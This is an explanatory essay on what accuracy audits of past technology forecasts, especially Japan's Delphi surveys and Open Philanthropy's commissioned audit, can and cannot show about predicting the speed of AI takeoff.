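# What scored technology foresight exercises teach about predicting AI takeoff speed

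## Technology foresight and the question of takeoff speed

Technology foresight is the organised study of which technologies may arrive over the next ten to thirty years or more, and when. Governments and research institutes usually run these studies, which are called foresight exercises. Japan has held a large one about every five years since 1969. The Japanese exercises centre on the Delphi survey, a questionnaire that experts answer in two or more rounds. Before each new round, the organisers show them a summary of the group's earlier answers. The survey produces a long list of possible developments, each with a forecast year.

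Many of those years have now passed, and a few researchers have carried out accuracy audits, comparing the old lists with what happened. The audits may bear on the question of AI takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI passes from one stated capability level to a much higher one. Nobody can yet settle that question by observation. But takeoff speed is the time between two events, and experts who date a series of technologies also record, often without meaning to, how long they thought each step would take.

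### From experts' answers to a published date

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, performance or rate of diffusion of a machine, material, technique or process. Foresight is broader. In *Shaping the Future*, Cuhls (2016) describes it as a systematic look at several possible futures for science, technology, the economy and society to find the research most likely to bring large benefits, whereas forecasting extends one selected topic into the future. Japanese organisers long used a single word, *yosoku*, for both, and the official English name of their exercises became "foresight" only with the eighth.

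The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to obtain a reliable expert consensus, which often substitutes for empirical evidence where none exists (Khodyakov 2023). Before that, committees were used. The National Research Council notes that in committees, forceful members tend to sway the others, irrelevant discussion tends to influence the outcome, and people who argue face to face tend to slide into agreement. Delphi organisers therefore keep the experts anonymous and control the communication between them. They express the group's view as a statistic, so that nobody has to negotiate an agreed text. After each round, they send the experts a summary of the answers and arguments and invite them to revise their answers. They stop after a set number of rounds, when the experts agree, or when the answers stop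 changing.

In an invented example, organisers ask eleven experts in 2000 when airports in cold countries will melt snow off their runways with heat stored since the summer. The first-round answers, in order, are 2009, 2012, 2014, 2015, 2018, 2022, 2025, 2028, 2032, 2045 and "never". The median is the middle answer, which is the sixth, 2022. The quartiles mark off roughly the middle half of the group. The lower quartile is the third answer, 2014, and the upper quartile is the ninth, 2032.

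The organisers send these three years back to the experts, along with some of the reasons they gave. The expert who wrote 2009 knows of a trial at a small airfield. The one who wrote 2045 points out that an airport would have to close a runway for months to lay the pipes. In the second round the answers are 2013, 2015, 2016, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024, 2035 and still "never". The published forecast is 2020, with quartiles of 2016 and 2024. The survey took place in 2000, so the forecast horizon is twenty years.

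That entry leaves out much of the information in the experts' answers. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so the expert who said "never" has the same effect on it as one who said 2050. The quartiles measure how far the experts disagree, but they give little indication of how unsure each expert is, since someone who wrote 2020 may have thought 2040 quite possible. The range from 2016 to 2024 therefore does not necessarily have an even chance of containing the true date.

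A narrow range of forecasts is not necessarily an accurate one. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes RAND's own trials, in which a wide first-round spread usually shrank with every later round. Experts may change their estimates because they have learned something from the others' reasons, or merely because they have seen the middle of the group's range, and some researchers argue that the pull towards consensus suppresses valuable information. The worry is greater for national surveys than for small panels. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, 2022) covered surveys with about 2,000 participants each on average. It found that organisers seldom asked for reasons at all, and it found problems in how they summarised the numbers between rounds and reported them at the end. The exchange about the airfield and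 the pipes is therefore closer to how the method is meant to work than to how it is commonly used.

### A gap is not a date

Suppose the same questionnaire has a second topic, cities melting snow off their main roads by the same method. The panel's median forecast is 2020 for runways and 2030 for roads. Each event is a milestone, and the ten years between them is the forecast gap. The table compares these forecasts with three possible outcomes. Errors are in years, and a plus sign means the event came later than forecast.

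| | Runways | Roads | Errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2000 | 2020 | 2030 | | 10 years |
| Same delay for both | 2028 | 2038 | +8, +8 | 10 years |
| Both dates nearly right | 2023 | 2027 | +3, −3 | 4 years |
| Everything takes half as long again | 2030 | 2045 | +10, +15 | 15 years |

If both events happen eight years later than forecast, the experts still get the gap between them exactly right. Where both dates are nearly right, the experts miss each by only three years, a respectable error for a forecast made two or three decades ahead, but the forecast gap is two and a half times the real one. A forecast gap is stretched if it is longer than the actual gap and compressed if it is shorter, as in the last row.

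The rule behind the table is short. Call the error on the first milestone e₁ and the error on the second e₂, each being the actual year minus the forecast year. Then

actual gap − forecast gap = e₂ − e₁.

An error common to both milestone dates cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. Finding that milestones arrived, say, five years later than forecast on average therefore doesn't show whether the forecast gaps between them were right. That depends on whether the delay grows or shrinks from one milestone to the next. If progress is simply slower than the experts assumed, more distant milestones are delayed more, and the forecast gaps are too short.

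*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, may have predicted a takeoff that was both too early and too fast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to roughly 75%. At the 65% rate, they calculated, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

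Published medians can also mislead readers about the gap experts expect between two developments. Suppose one expert expects heated runways in 2010 and heated roads in 2040, a second expects them in 2020 and 2022, and a third in 2030 and 2032. The median is 2020 for runways and 2032 for roads, which suggests a gap of twelve years. But two of the experts expect a gap of two years, and the other expects thirty. If organisers ask about each topic separately and publish only the medians, readers cannot recover the gaps the experts expected.

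### What counts as takeoff

AI takeoff speed is also hard to predict because people disagree about which two milestones to use. The research group AI Impacts loosely describes takeoff as AI going from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence, and notes that the specific criteria are generally ambiguous.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* explains, Bostrom models the rate of improvement as the effort going into the problem divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely because effort should rise once machines contribute to it and recalcitrance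 may well fall. The guide concludes that this argument does not hold.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that the worse version will already transform the economy. The test measures smoothness more than duration. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense could be over sooner in calendar time than a fast one. The label is also a poor guide to dates, as Christiano's own expectations illustrate. By November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) was reporting in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano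 predicted very rapid progress very soon.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts the years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes profitably, and within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the work. Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

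The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, divides AI progress into named levels. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company building advanced AI, and a Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of the company's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company would rather rely on a Superhuman AI Researcher alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They now expect this level in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The higher levels are an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional. Takeoff speed can be measured between any two levels, and Automated Coder to superintelligence is a common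 choice.

These definitions measure different stretches of time. Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so a forecaster could consistently expect several years on Davidson's measure and a few months on Bostrom's. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* draws a further distinction that applies to all of the definitions, between a takeoff in capabilities (what AI can do) and a takeoff in impact (what it changes). Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could hold back the impact of very capable systems for decades. Economic measures also lag, so dangerous abilities might exist well before they show up in output. The same issue arises in foresight surveys, where the dates given for a working prototype and for everyday use can be very different.

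### Why the gap matters, and why old forecasts might help

Much of the preparation for advanced AI can only happen during takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that the most useful systems for testing safety methods are those that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff shortens the time in which they exist. It also leaves less time for early accidents to serve as warnings, for other companies and countries to catch up with the leader, and for lawmakers to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that society would have to settle large questions, such as the rights of digital beings, far faster than its institutions were built to work, with no room for slow trial and error. Two forecasters who agree on when superintelligence will arrive may still recommend different policies if one expects a visible run-up of five years and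 the other expects five weeks.

There have been no AI takeoffs, so forecasters cannot look up how long earlier ones lasted. They build models instead, but these also need judgement. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Old foresight exercises offer a way to check such judgement, because many of the outcomes are now known for the older surveys. These exercises go back to studies such as Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). A single large survey can include up to about 450 items, and some of the topics build on one another, as heated roads build on heated runways.

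The comparison is loose. Davidson expects AI to speed up the research that produces better AI, whereas a heated runway does not help engineers develop heated roads. Cuhls has a more basic objection and calls it "nonsense" to evaluate foresight results directly as predictions, because the exercises exist partly to shape what happens. In 1972, for example, Japanese ministries used Delphi results to signal that companies should bet on the fax machine. In other cases policymakers stopped supporting a technology because their priorities had changed, and an audit would count that as a failed forecast. Policy decisions can also distort the gap between two technologies. If a ministry funds the first and drops the second, the time between them grows, however well the experts understood the engineering.

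## How an old forecast is scored

To score an old forecast, researchers have to decide what it meant, find out whether the event happened, and settle on a year. These steps take judgement, and different choices can give the same forecasters very different scores. Mullins (2018) explains these choices in unusual detail in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, an audit of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to learn how far the organisation could trust such forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) had already used much the same method for technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Mullins extended it to subjects such as population, energy and the economy.

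### From a sentence to a verdict

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, among them Gordon and Helmer's study. The auditors dropped one that only repeated other people's forecasts, and extracted 769 forecasts from the rest. They treated a sentence with two claims as two forecasts and left out statements too vague to measure. To interpret the forecasts consistently, they used a dictionary that defined imprecise words. "Soon" meant within one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. "Probably" counted as a firm prediction, while "perhaps" counted as no prediction.

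Only eight of the 769 forecasts failed at this stage, but the vaguest statements had never entered the database. Vague forecasters are therefore less likely to be scored than precise ones. If experts also write more vaguely about the things they understand least, the scored forecasts will be easier than average.

The auditors established the outcome of 435 of the 761 remaining forecasts, or 57%, and set the others aside for lack of time or information. They wanted two independent sources for each event, but accepted one for 15% of the forecasts they verified, mostly where a single body keeps the figures. Even a precise number can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. The auditors found two sources, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

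The auditors then judged whether and when each event had happened, and rated how much interpretation they had needed to decide. For 41% of the forecasts, they needed a moderate amount or a lot. For example, Gordon and Helmer's experts predicted in 1964 that the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been around since 1942, so the auditors suspected they were misreading the forecast.

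Judges also know how things turned out, which can make a vague forecast look correct. The same experts expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people, but a judge who has used the internet will be tempted to call it a hit.

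The temptation to grade generously is stronger when forecasters grade their own forecasts. In 1997 the futurist Andy Hines and two colleagues published 107 forecasts about the world of 2025. Hines graded them in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), sixteen years before the target date. One was that people in rich countries would use a third less energy than in 1990. Hines wrote that this would not happen by 2025 on present trends, yet graded it "on track" because attitudes to energy seemed to be changing.

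Independent judges avoid that conflict of interest, but they can still disagree. The research group Arb scored predictions from a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave the same article to language models from 2024. The more consistent model extracted between 12 and 17 predictions per run. In a typical run, ten predictions matched ones on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same grade as Arb did on a three-point scale.

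### One set of forecasts, several scores

In an invented example, a panel in 1990 forecasts that a car ferry will first dock itself in 2000, but none does until 2004. Mullins uses four main measures, which rate this forecast differently.

Realisation records whether the event has happened by the time of the audit. It has, so the forecast counts as realised. Success is stricter. The event must fall within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year:

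|actual year − forecast year| ≤ 0.3 × horizon.

A ten-year horizon allows three years either way, so the window for the 2000 forecast runs from 1997 to 2003. The event happened in 2004, so the forecast fails by one year. The signed timing error is the actual year minus the forecast year, or +4. The absolute timing error ignores direction and is also 4. Auditors need both, because the signed errors for one event ten years early and another ten years late average to zero.

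The table adds four more invented forecasts from the same panel. The audit takes place in 2020.

| Event | Forecast | Actual | Signed error | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes unload a ship unattended | 2000 | 1998 | −2 | yes |
| A car ferry docks itself | 2000 | 2004 | +4 | no |
| Sensors find cracks in a hull at sea | 2005 | 2004 | −1 | yes |
| A ship crosses an ocean without a crew | 2010 | not yet | more than +10 | no |
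| A ferry runs on hydrogen | 2000 | not yet | more than +20 | no |

The panel's realisation rate is 60% and its success rate is 40%. For the three events that have happened, the average signed error is +0.3 years and the average absolute error is 2.3 years. Someone could use these figures to report either that most of the forecasts came true, with dates right to within a few months on average, or that most of them failed.

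The width of the window matters just as much. If the auditor allows only 10% of the horizon, the success rate falls to 20%, and at 40% it rises to 60%. Mullins acknowledges that the 30% figure is subjective and tests other values from 0% to 100%.

This kind of window also grows with the forecast horizon. A four-year miss counts as a failure on a ten-year forecast but a success on a twenty-year one. At thirty years, an event can arrive nine years early or late and still count. Short-range and long-range forecasts can therefore have equal success rates even when the long-range ones miss by many more years. This is a serious limitation for estimating takeoff speed, because the gap to be estimated may be shorter than the error the rule allows. When forecasters gave a range, Mullins uses that range as the window, so the experts who allowed 1971 to 1991 for the data store had twenty years in which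 to be right.

Realisation is also a flawed measure, because it depends heavily on a forecast's wording. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as realised, because someone had built one, but not a forecast that they would be commonplace. Some audits, including those of the Japanese surveys, also have a grade for partly realised forecasts, which can be generous. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005, when they reached only 36%. If the best cells had been at 34% when the forecaster wrote, only a third of the predicted improvement would have happened.

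Muehlhauser objects that Mullins treats every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen, even when the forecast wasn't about timing. Suppose someone predicts in 1980 that a country will harvest 30 million tonnes of wheat in 2000. The country reaches that figure in one unusually good year, 1983, and harvests 29.9 million tonnes in 2000. The forecast was almost exactly right about the harvest, but an auditor who looks for the first year at 30 million records an error of −17 years. Mullins removed twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years before running the statistics, which left 423. In five of those twelve, the auditors had dated the event to before the forecast was made.

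### Events that have not happened yet

The panel's average signed error of +0.3 years makes it look punctual only because the average leaves out the two events that had not happened by 2020. Their final errors are unknown, but the ocean crossing is more than ten years late and the hydrogen ferry more than twenty. With those minimum figures included, the average for all five forecasts is at least +6.2 years.

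Mullins also left such forecasts out, on the grounds that an event that has not occurred cannot have a timing error. The results list timing errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts, including 19 of the 58 expert forecasts. On average, those 19 events came 6.3 years earlier than forecast, which makes the experts look too cautious. But if the other 39 events came just over three years later than forecast on average, the mean error for all 58 would be zero. If an event forecast for 2000 had still not happened when the audit appeared in 2018, it was already 18 years late.

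This calculation is rough. The auditors did not record when forecasts that something would stay the same had failed, so some of the 39 may not be late events. Removing the outliers also made the average later, since nine of the twelve events had come early. Still, the average for 19 forecasts is poor evidence about the timing of all 58.

The median is less affected by missing dates. From lowest to highest, the invented panel's errors are −2, −1, +4, more than +10 and more than +20, so the median is +4 however late the last two events happen. The median stops working when more than half of the dates are missing, as they are for Mullins's experts.

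Survival analysis is a more complete solution. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They count each patient for as long as they followed that patient, then remove the patient from the calculation without assuming a date of death. An auditor can treat unresolved forecasts the same way.

To see how this works, suppose the panel had forecast the hydrogen ferry for 2018 instead of 2000. By 2020 the auditor would know only that it was more than two years late. The calculation starts with all five events still to come and moves from the earliest error to the latest:

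- At −2 the cranes arrive, which leaves four-fifths of the events outstanding.
- At −1 the hull sensors arrive, which leaves three-fifths.
- At +2 the hydrogen ferry drops out, because the auditor has not been able to follow it any further.
- At +4 the self-docking ferry arrives. It was one of two events that the auditor was still following, so the outstanding share halves, from three-fifths to three-tenths.

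The auditor estimates that 70% of the events arrive no later than four years after their forecast date. Leaving out the hydrogen ferry would have given 75%, and counting it as a miss at four years would have given 60%. The method assumes that events that drop out would have arrived at the same rate as those that remain. It cannot show when the last events will happen, or whether they will.

Leaving out unresolved forecasts biases the scoring of gaps between events as well as dates. The panel put the self-docking ferry in 2000 and the crewless crossing in 2010, a gap of ten years. The ferry came in 2004 and the crossing had not happened by 2020, so the actual gap is more than sixteen years and the forecast gap was too short. An auditor who studies only pairs in which both events have happened will exclude this pair but keep pairs in which the second event followed quickly, and so will underestimate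 how often forecast gaps were too short.

### Better than a guess?

A success rate means little until readers know how often someone would succeed by guessing. Mullins imagines a guesser who picks a horizon at random from 1 to 36 years. The event then happens at random within a period of 59 years, which is the longest horizon plus the largest timing error left after the outliers had gone. For a horizon of *t* years, the success window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, counting the forecast year itself. The chance of success is therefore

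(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59.

That comes to 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a thirty-year one. The average over all 36 horizons is 21%.

This baseline is sensitive to its assumptions. The real forecasts all had horizons of at least ten years, and starting the average at ten years instead of one raises the guesser's success rate from 21% to 25%. A period longer than 59 years would lower the rate. The guesser also has an advantage over the real forecasters, because in this model the event always happens.

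Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method beat the guesser does not follow from the test. Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly worse than the guesser's 21%, and counted any method that did not as better than guessing. Expert forecasts passed with a success rate of 17%. With only 58 expert forecasts, the shortfall could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that the experts did better than guessing.

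Muehlhauser does not find this baseline convincing either, and prefers the way the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political forecasters. Tetlock gave them fixed answers that covered every possibility, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A random guesser gets a question like that right one time in three. A forecast that ferries will dock themselves in 2000 has no such list of alternatives. Auditors could instead compare it with a simple continuation of an earlier trend or with the answers of educated non-experts at the time, but usually nobody had measured the trend or asked the non-experts.

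### How much an audit can teach

Muehlhauser had hoped to find out how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be, but reports in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. He also advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's audit. The reasons include vague wording, the lack of a baseline, and the fact that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a fine result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure of each, but a bad one for someone who claimed to be 90% sure.

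The forecasters may also not have tried very hard to be accurate, because organisers seldom planned to check the forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever did. A poor score might therefore reflect weak incentives more than the limits of what experts can foresee.

It is also hard to tell why one group of forecasts did better than another. Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's audit came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, and all the forecasts based on qualitative trends came from a single 1976 NASA report on space technology. A difference between the two groups could come from the method, the subject, the period or the people involved. Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning forecasters to different methods and giving them all the same questions, but they would have to wait at least ten years for the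 results.

Muehlhauser doubts that the old exercises resemble the forecasting people want to do now. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff had practised putting probabilities on their beliefs, and they were forecasting different things from the old exercises, often in a hurry. Anyone using Delphi surveys to judge estimates of AI takeoff has the same difficulty.

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-head of Open Philanthropy, was more optimistic in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned Arb to score nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and that the scorers could call right or wrong, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Of the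 difficult predictions, Asimov got 48% right and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only one of 17 right.

Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. But the scorers applied the same rules to all three writers, so a rubric that was too strict or too lenient would have affected them all and is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between Clarke and Heinlein. An audit can therefore rank groups of forecasters even when nobody knows what counts as a good score.

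Karnofsky also argues that people can be overconfident and still have useful foresight. Judges found that about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. Muehlhauser read the forecasts as claims made with 90–95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thinks getting 40–50% of interesting predictions right is a respectable record.

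This defence works best when the groups faced similar questions and had equally long for their forecasts to come true. If one group wrote more vaguely, auditors may have missed more of its failures. Difficulty ratings help when the questions were unequal, but the raters usually know the answers, and a prediction that came true can look obvious afterwards. Scoring everyone alike also doesn't answer the objections about incentives, causes and relevance. An auditor may be able to establish that one panel's dates were better than another's without knowing why, or whether the better panel was accurate enough to estimate a two-year gap.

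## Japan's Delphi surveys, checked decades later

Muehlhauser found almost no sign that the people behind old forecasting studies had gone back to check them, but Japan is an exception. Its government published its first national Delphi survey in 1971, and the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over with the fifth. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) calls Japan the only country to have kept such a series going without a break.

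The surveys grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992, and each of the first five drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses. Each topic is a short statement, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine", and experts estimate when it will happen over a horizon of roughly thirty years. The wording also specifies how far the technology has to get, from scientists explaining a phenomenon or engineers developing a technique to practical or widespread use.

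The organisers of the fifth survey had experts grade the topics of the first, and organisers added one more old survey to the review each time up to the ninth. For the ninth, twelve expert panels graded the topics of the first five surveys as of the end of 2009. They classed each topic as fully, partly or not realised, and discussed why the unrealised ones had failed.

### About 70%, counting partial successes

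The panels judged about 70% of the topics at least partly realised. Yokoo takes this as evidence that the surveys are reasonably reliable, but that conclusion depends on how much a partial grade should count. The panels gave partial grades when only some of a topic had come true or when its wording was open to interpretation. In 2009 they gave one to a forecast that engineers would develop artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, and another to a forecast that human efforts would help bring the earth's heat budget into balance.

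Yokoo found that older surveys had a larger share of fully realised topics, but about 30% of topics remained unrealised whatever the survey's age. Apparently, partly realised topics tend to be completed eventually, but few unrealised ones are realised later. Yokoo suggests that the unrealised topics either need more than a few decades or have become obsolete.

NISTEP did not repeat the review for its tenth and eleventh surveys. It later commissioned a new one from the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, which published the results in *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2023). The reviewers first searched press releases and news reports for evidence about each topic. They then sent NISTEP's network of experts a questionnaire about the topics they could not settle, and finally asked experienced specialists to confirm or complete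 the grades.

This review covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again found about 70% at least partly realised. The figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, because its only fifth-survey topics were 147 that the 2009 panels had marked as unrealised. If none of those had happened since, the rate for the sixth and seventh surveys would be 77%, and if all of them had, it would be 67%. Either way, those two surveys did about as well as the first five.

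A realisation rate also leaves out technologies that nobody put on the list. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched about 10,000 topics across all twelve surveys for mentions of AI. They found 13 in the fourth survey and 14 in the fifth, but only one in the eighth and none in the ninth, which NISTEP published in 2010. The number rose to 44 in the twelfth. Because the ninth survey had no topics that mentioned AI, its realisation rate does not reflect its failure to forecast the AI boom of the following decade.

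### Why fewer topics were fully realised

In the 2009 review, forecasts from older surveys had had more time to come true than those from newer ones. For a fairer comparison, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey* listed the grades each survey had received about twenty years after it took place.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | At least partly |
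|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 64% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 71% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 71% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 68% |

The second row differs from the institute's own chart, which shows 63% of the second survey's topics as partly realised and 16% as unrealised. The original tables, in NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), give 42% and 37%. The chart probably counts the fully realised topics twice, since 63% is the total for full and partial realisation together.

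The share of topics fully realised fell by almost two-thirds, but the share left unrealised also fell, from 36% to 32%. Slower technological progress is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have left more topics unrealised. It could still have played a part if the panels had also become more willing to rate topics as partly realised.

There is better evidence that the topics became harder. The institute sorted them by how soon the experts expected them to be realised, and the share of short-range topics fell from 24% in the first survey to under 2% in the fifth. The share of topics about explaining a phenomenon or reaching widespread use grew from 20% to 33%. The institute notes that widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so graders often settle on "partly realised".

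A rough calculation suggests that these changes account for only part of the fall. If no topic about explanation or widespread use was ever fully realised, then 35% of the first survey's other topics, which made up 80% of the total, must have been fully realised to produce the overall rate of 28%. At the same 35%, the fifth survey's other topics, which made up 67% of its total, would have produced an overall rate of 23%, but the actual rate was 10%.

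The loss of short-range topics has an effect of similar size. When panels graded the first survey in 1996, they judged 45% of the topics with the earliest forecast dates to be fully realised. If that was typical of short-range topics, losing nearly all of them would also lower the overall rate from 28% to about 23%. Together, the two effects explain about half of the fall. Topics may also have become harder in ways these categories don't capture.

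Changes in grading could account for some of the rest. In 1989, panels judged 28% of the first survey's topics fully realised, but in 1996 they judged only 26% fully realised, despite seven more years of technological progress. The panels may have become stricter or graded a different selection of topics. In 1996 they left out unrealised topics that weren't yet due, but kept topics that had come true early. Counting every topic lowers the second survey's rate of full realisation from 21% to 17%. Yokoo mentions no such exclusion in the 2009 review, so the fifth survey may have faced a stricter test than the second.

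One group of judges could test whether harder topics or stricter grading explthe fall by regrading a sample from each survey under the same rules, using the state of technology twenty years after that survey. If the fall disappeared, the old panels' grading would be responsible. Without such a test, the falling rate is poor evidence that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting. A future rise could be equally poor evidence that they had improved. NISTEP's *Conducting the Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2018) notes that recent surveys consist largely of topics experts expect fairly soon, and such topics tend to have higher realisation rates.

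### Fields and reasons for failure

Realisation rates differ much more between fields than between surveys. The table gives some of the first survey's results, as the panels graded them in 1996.

| Field | Fully realised | At least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 49% | 78% |
| Information | 34% | 65% |
| Food and agriculture | 29% | 77% |
| Health and medical care | 19% | 82% |
| Energy | 13% | 25% |
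| Traffic and transportation | 10% | 25% |

Health ranks first in this table if partly realised topics count, but behind information and materials if only fully realised ones do. The energy and transport results are based on only 24 and 20 topics, but both fields also did badly in the second survey and in the 2009 review. That review found the highest rates of at least partial realisation in health, life science, safety and the environment, and a high rate of full realisation in information and communications. Environmental topics from the second survey had done less well, with only 6% fully realised and 55% at least partly realised as of 1996.

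Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall. In medicine and health care, the panels cited it for more than 75% of the unrealised topics. An HIV vaccine, which experts had expected in 2003, is one example.

Cost was often an obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. Some forecasts depended on prices. The second survey took place soon after the 1973 oil crisis, when experts had good reason to expect demand for alternatives such as liquefied coal. Oil prices later settled, and the alternatives were too expensive to compete. The experts may have got the forecast wrong even though they understood the engineering well.

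Social obstacles delayed other topics that were technically feasible. The panels blamed these obstacles for Japan's failure to begin disposing of solidified high-level nuclear waste by 2009, and for organ transplants not approaching European and American levels. Social obstacles and low demand explained a larger share of the failures in the first two surveys, which had more topics about society. Technical difficulty was a more prominent cause in later surveys.

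In electronics and communications, a rival technology often met the predicted need first. The fifth survey's experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital service over telephone lines, to cover almost every country by 2004. People got worldwide digital connections through the internet instead. The panels also marked electronic newspapers, specified as scrambled broadcasts to subscribers, as unrealised for lack of demand, though millions of people were reading the news online by then. In both cases the experts named the wrong technology but were right that people would have something that did the same job.

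Most definitions of AI takeoff are based on what AI can do, not how it is built, so an expert could be wrong about the method and still be right about when a capability arrives. The Japanese grades do not separate errors about method from errors about timing.

Topics the experts considered important were more likely to come true. In the first survey, 78% of topics with an importance score above 90 were at least partly realised by 1996, compared with 32% of those below 40. Experts may be better at forecasting important technologies, but governments and companies also put more money into them. Cuhls's objection that foresight helps shape the future applies here, because a high score in a government survey may itself attract funding.

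### Realised, but when?

These reviews don't record when the topics came true, which is the main problem with using them to study takeoff speed. Yokoo explains that the reviewers did not compare expected with actual years because the year of realisation is sometimes difficult to identify. If experts in 1971 expected a technology by 1985 and it arrived in 2008, it counts towards the 70% just as if it had arrived on time.

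We therefore cannot tell from the reviews whether the experts predicted the time between technologies correctly. If the experts predicted one technology for 1980 and another for 1990, and the 2009 panels marked both as realised, the second could have arrived one year after the first, twenty-five years after it, or before it. Yokoo mentions some topics that experts postponed from survey to survey and others that arrived early, but these examples were not chosen to represent the whole list.

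Since the eighth survey in 2005, NISTEP has published separate dates for when a technology first works and when people in Japan begin to use it, which will give auditors more to check. But NISTEP's *Overview of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) shows that experts now mostly choose from five-year bands, such as 2031–2035. An expert who expects two milestones three years apart may have to put them in the same band.

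The sixth survey comes closest to checking the forecast dates. It grouped the topics of the first two surveys by forecast date, and the table gives the share of each group that had been at least partly realised by 1996. Unlike the field results, these figures include topics that weren't due yet.

| Forecast date | First survey (1971) | Second survey (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1980 | 86% of 29 topics | none |
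| 1981–1985 | 76% of 212 | 87% of 15 |
| 1986–1990 | 59% of 244 | 71% of 217 |
| 1991–1995 | 35% of 75 | 54% of 239 |
| 1996–2000 | 26% of 47 | 30% of 130 |
| 2001 or later | 22% of 37 | 18% of 55 |

The table gives a minimum delay for some topics. In the first survey, 24% of the topics forecast for 1981–1985 had not even partly happened by 1996, so they were more than ten years late. Of the topics forecast for 1986–1990, 41% had not even partly happened by 1996, so they were more than five years late. For the topics that did happen, the table shows only that they happened by 1996.

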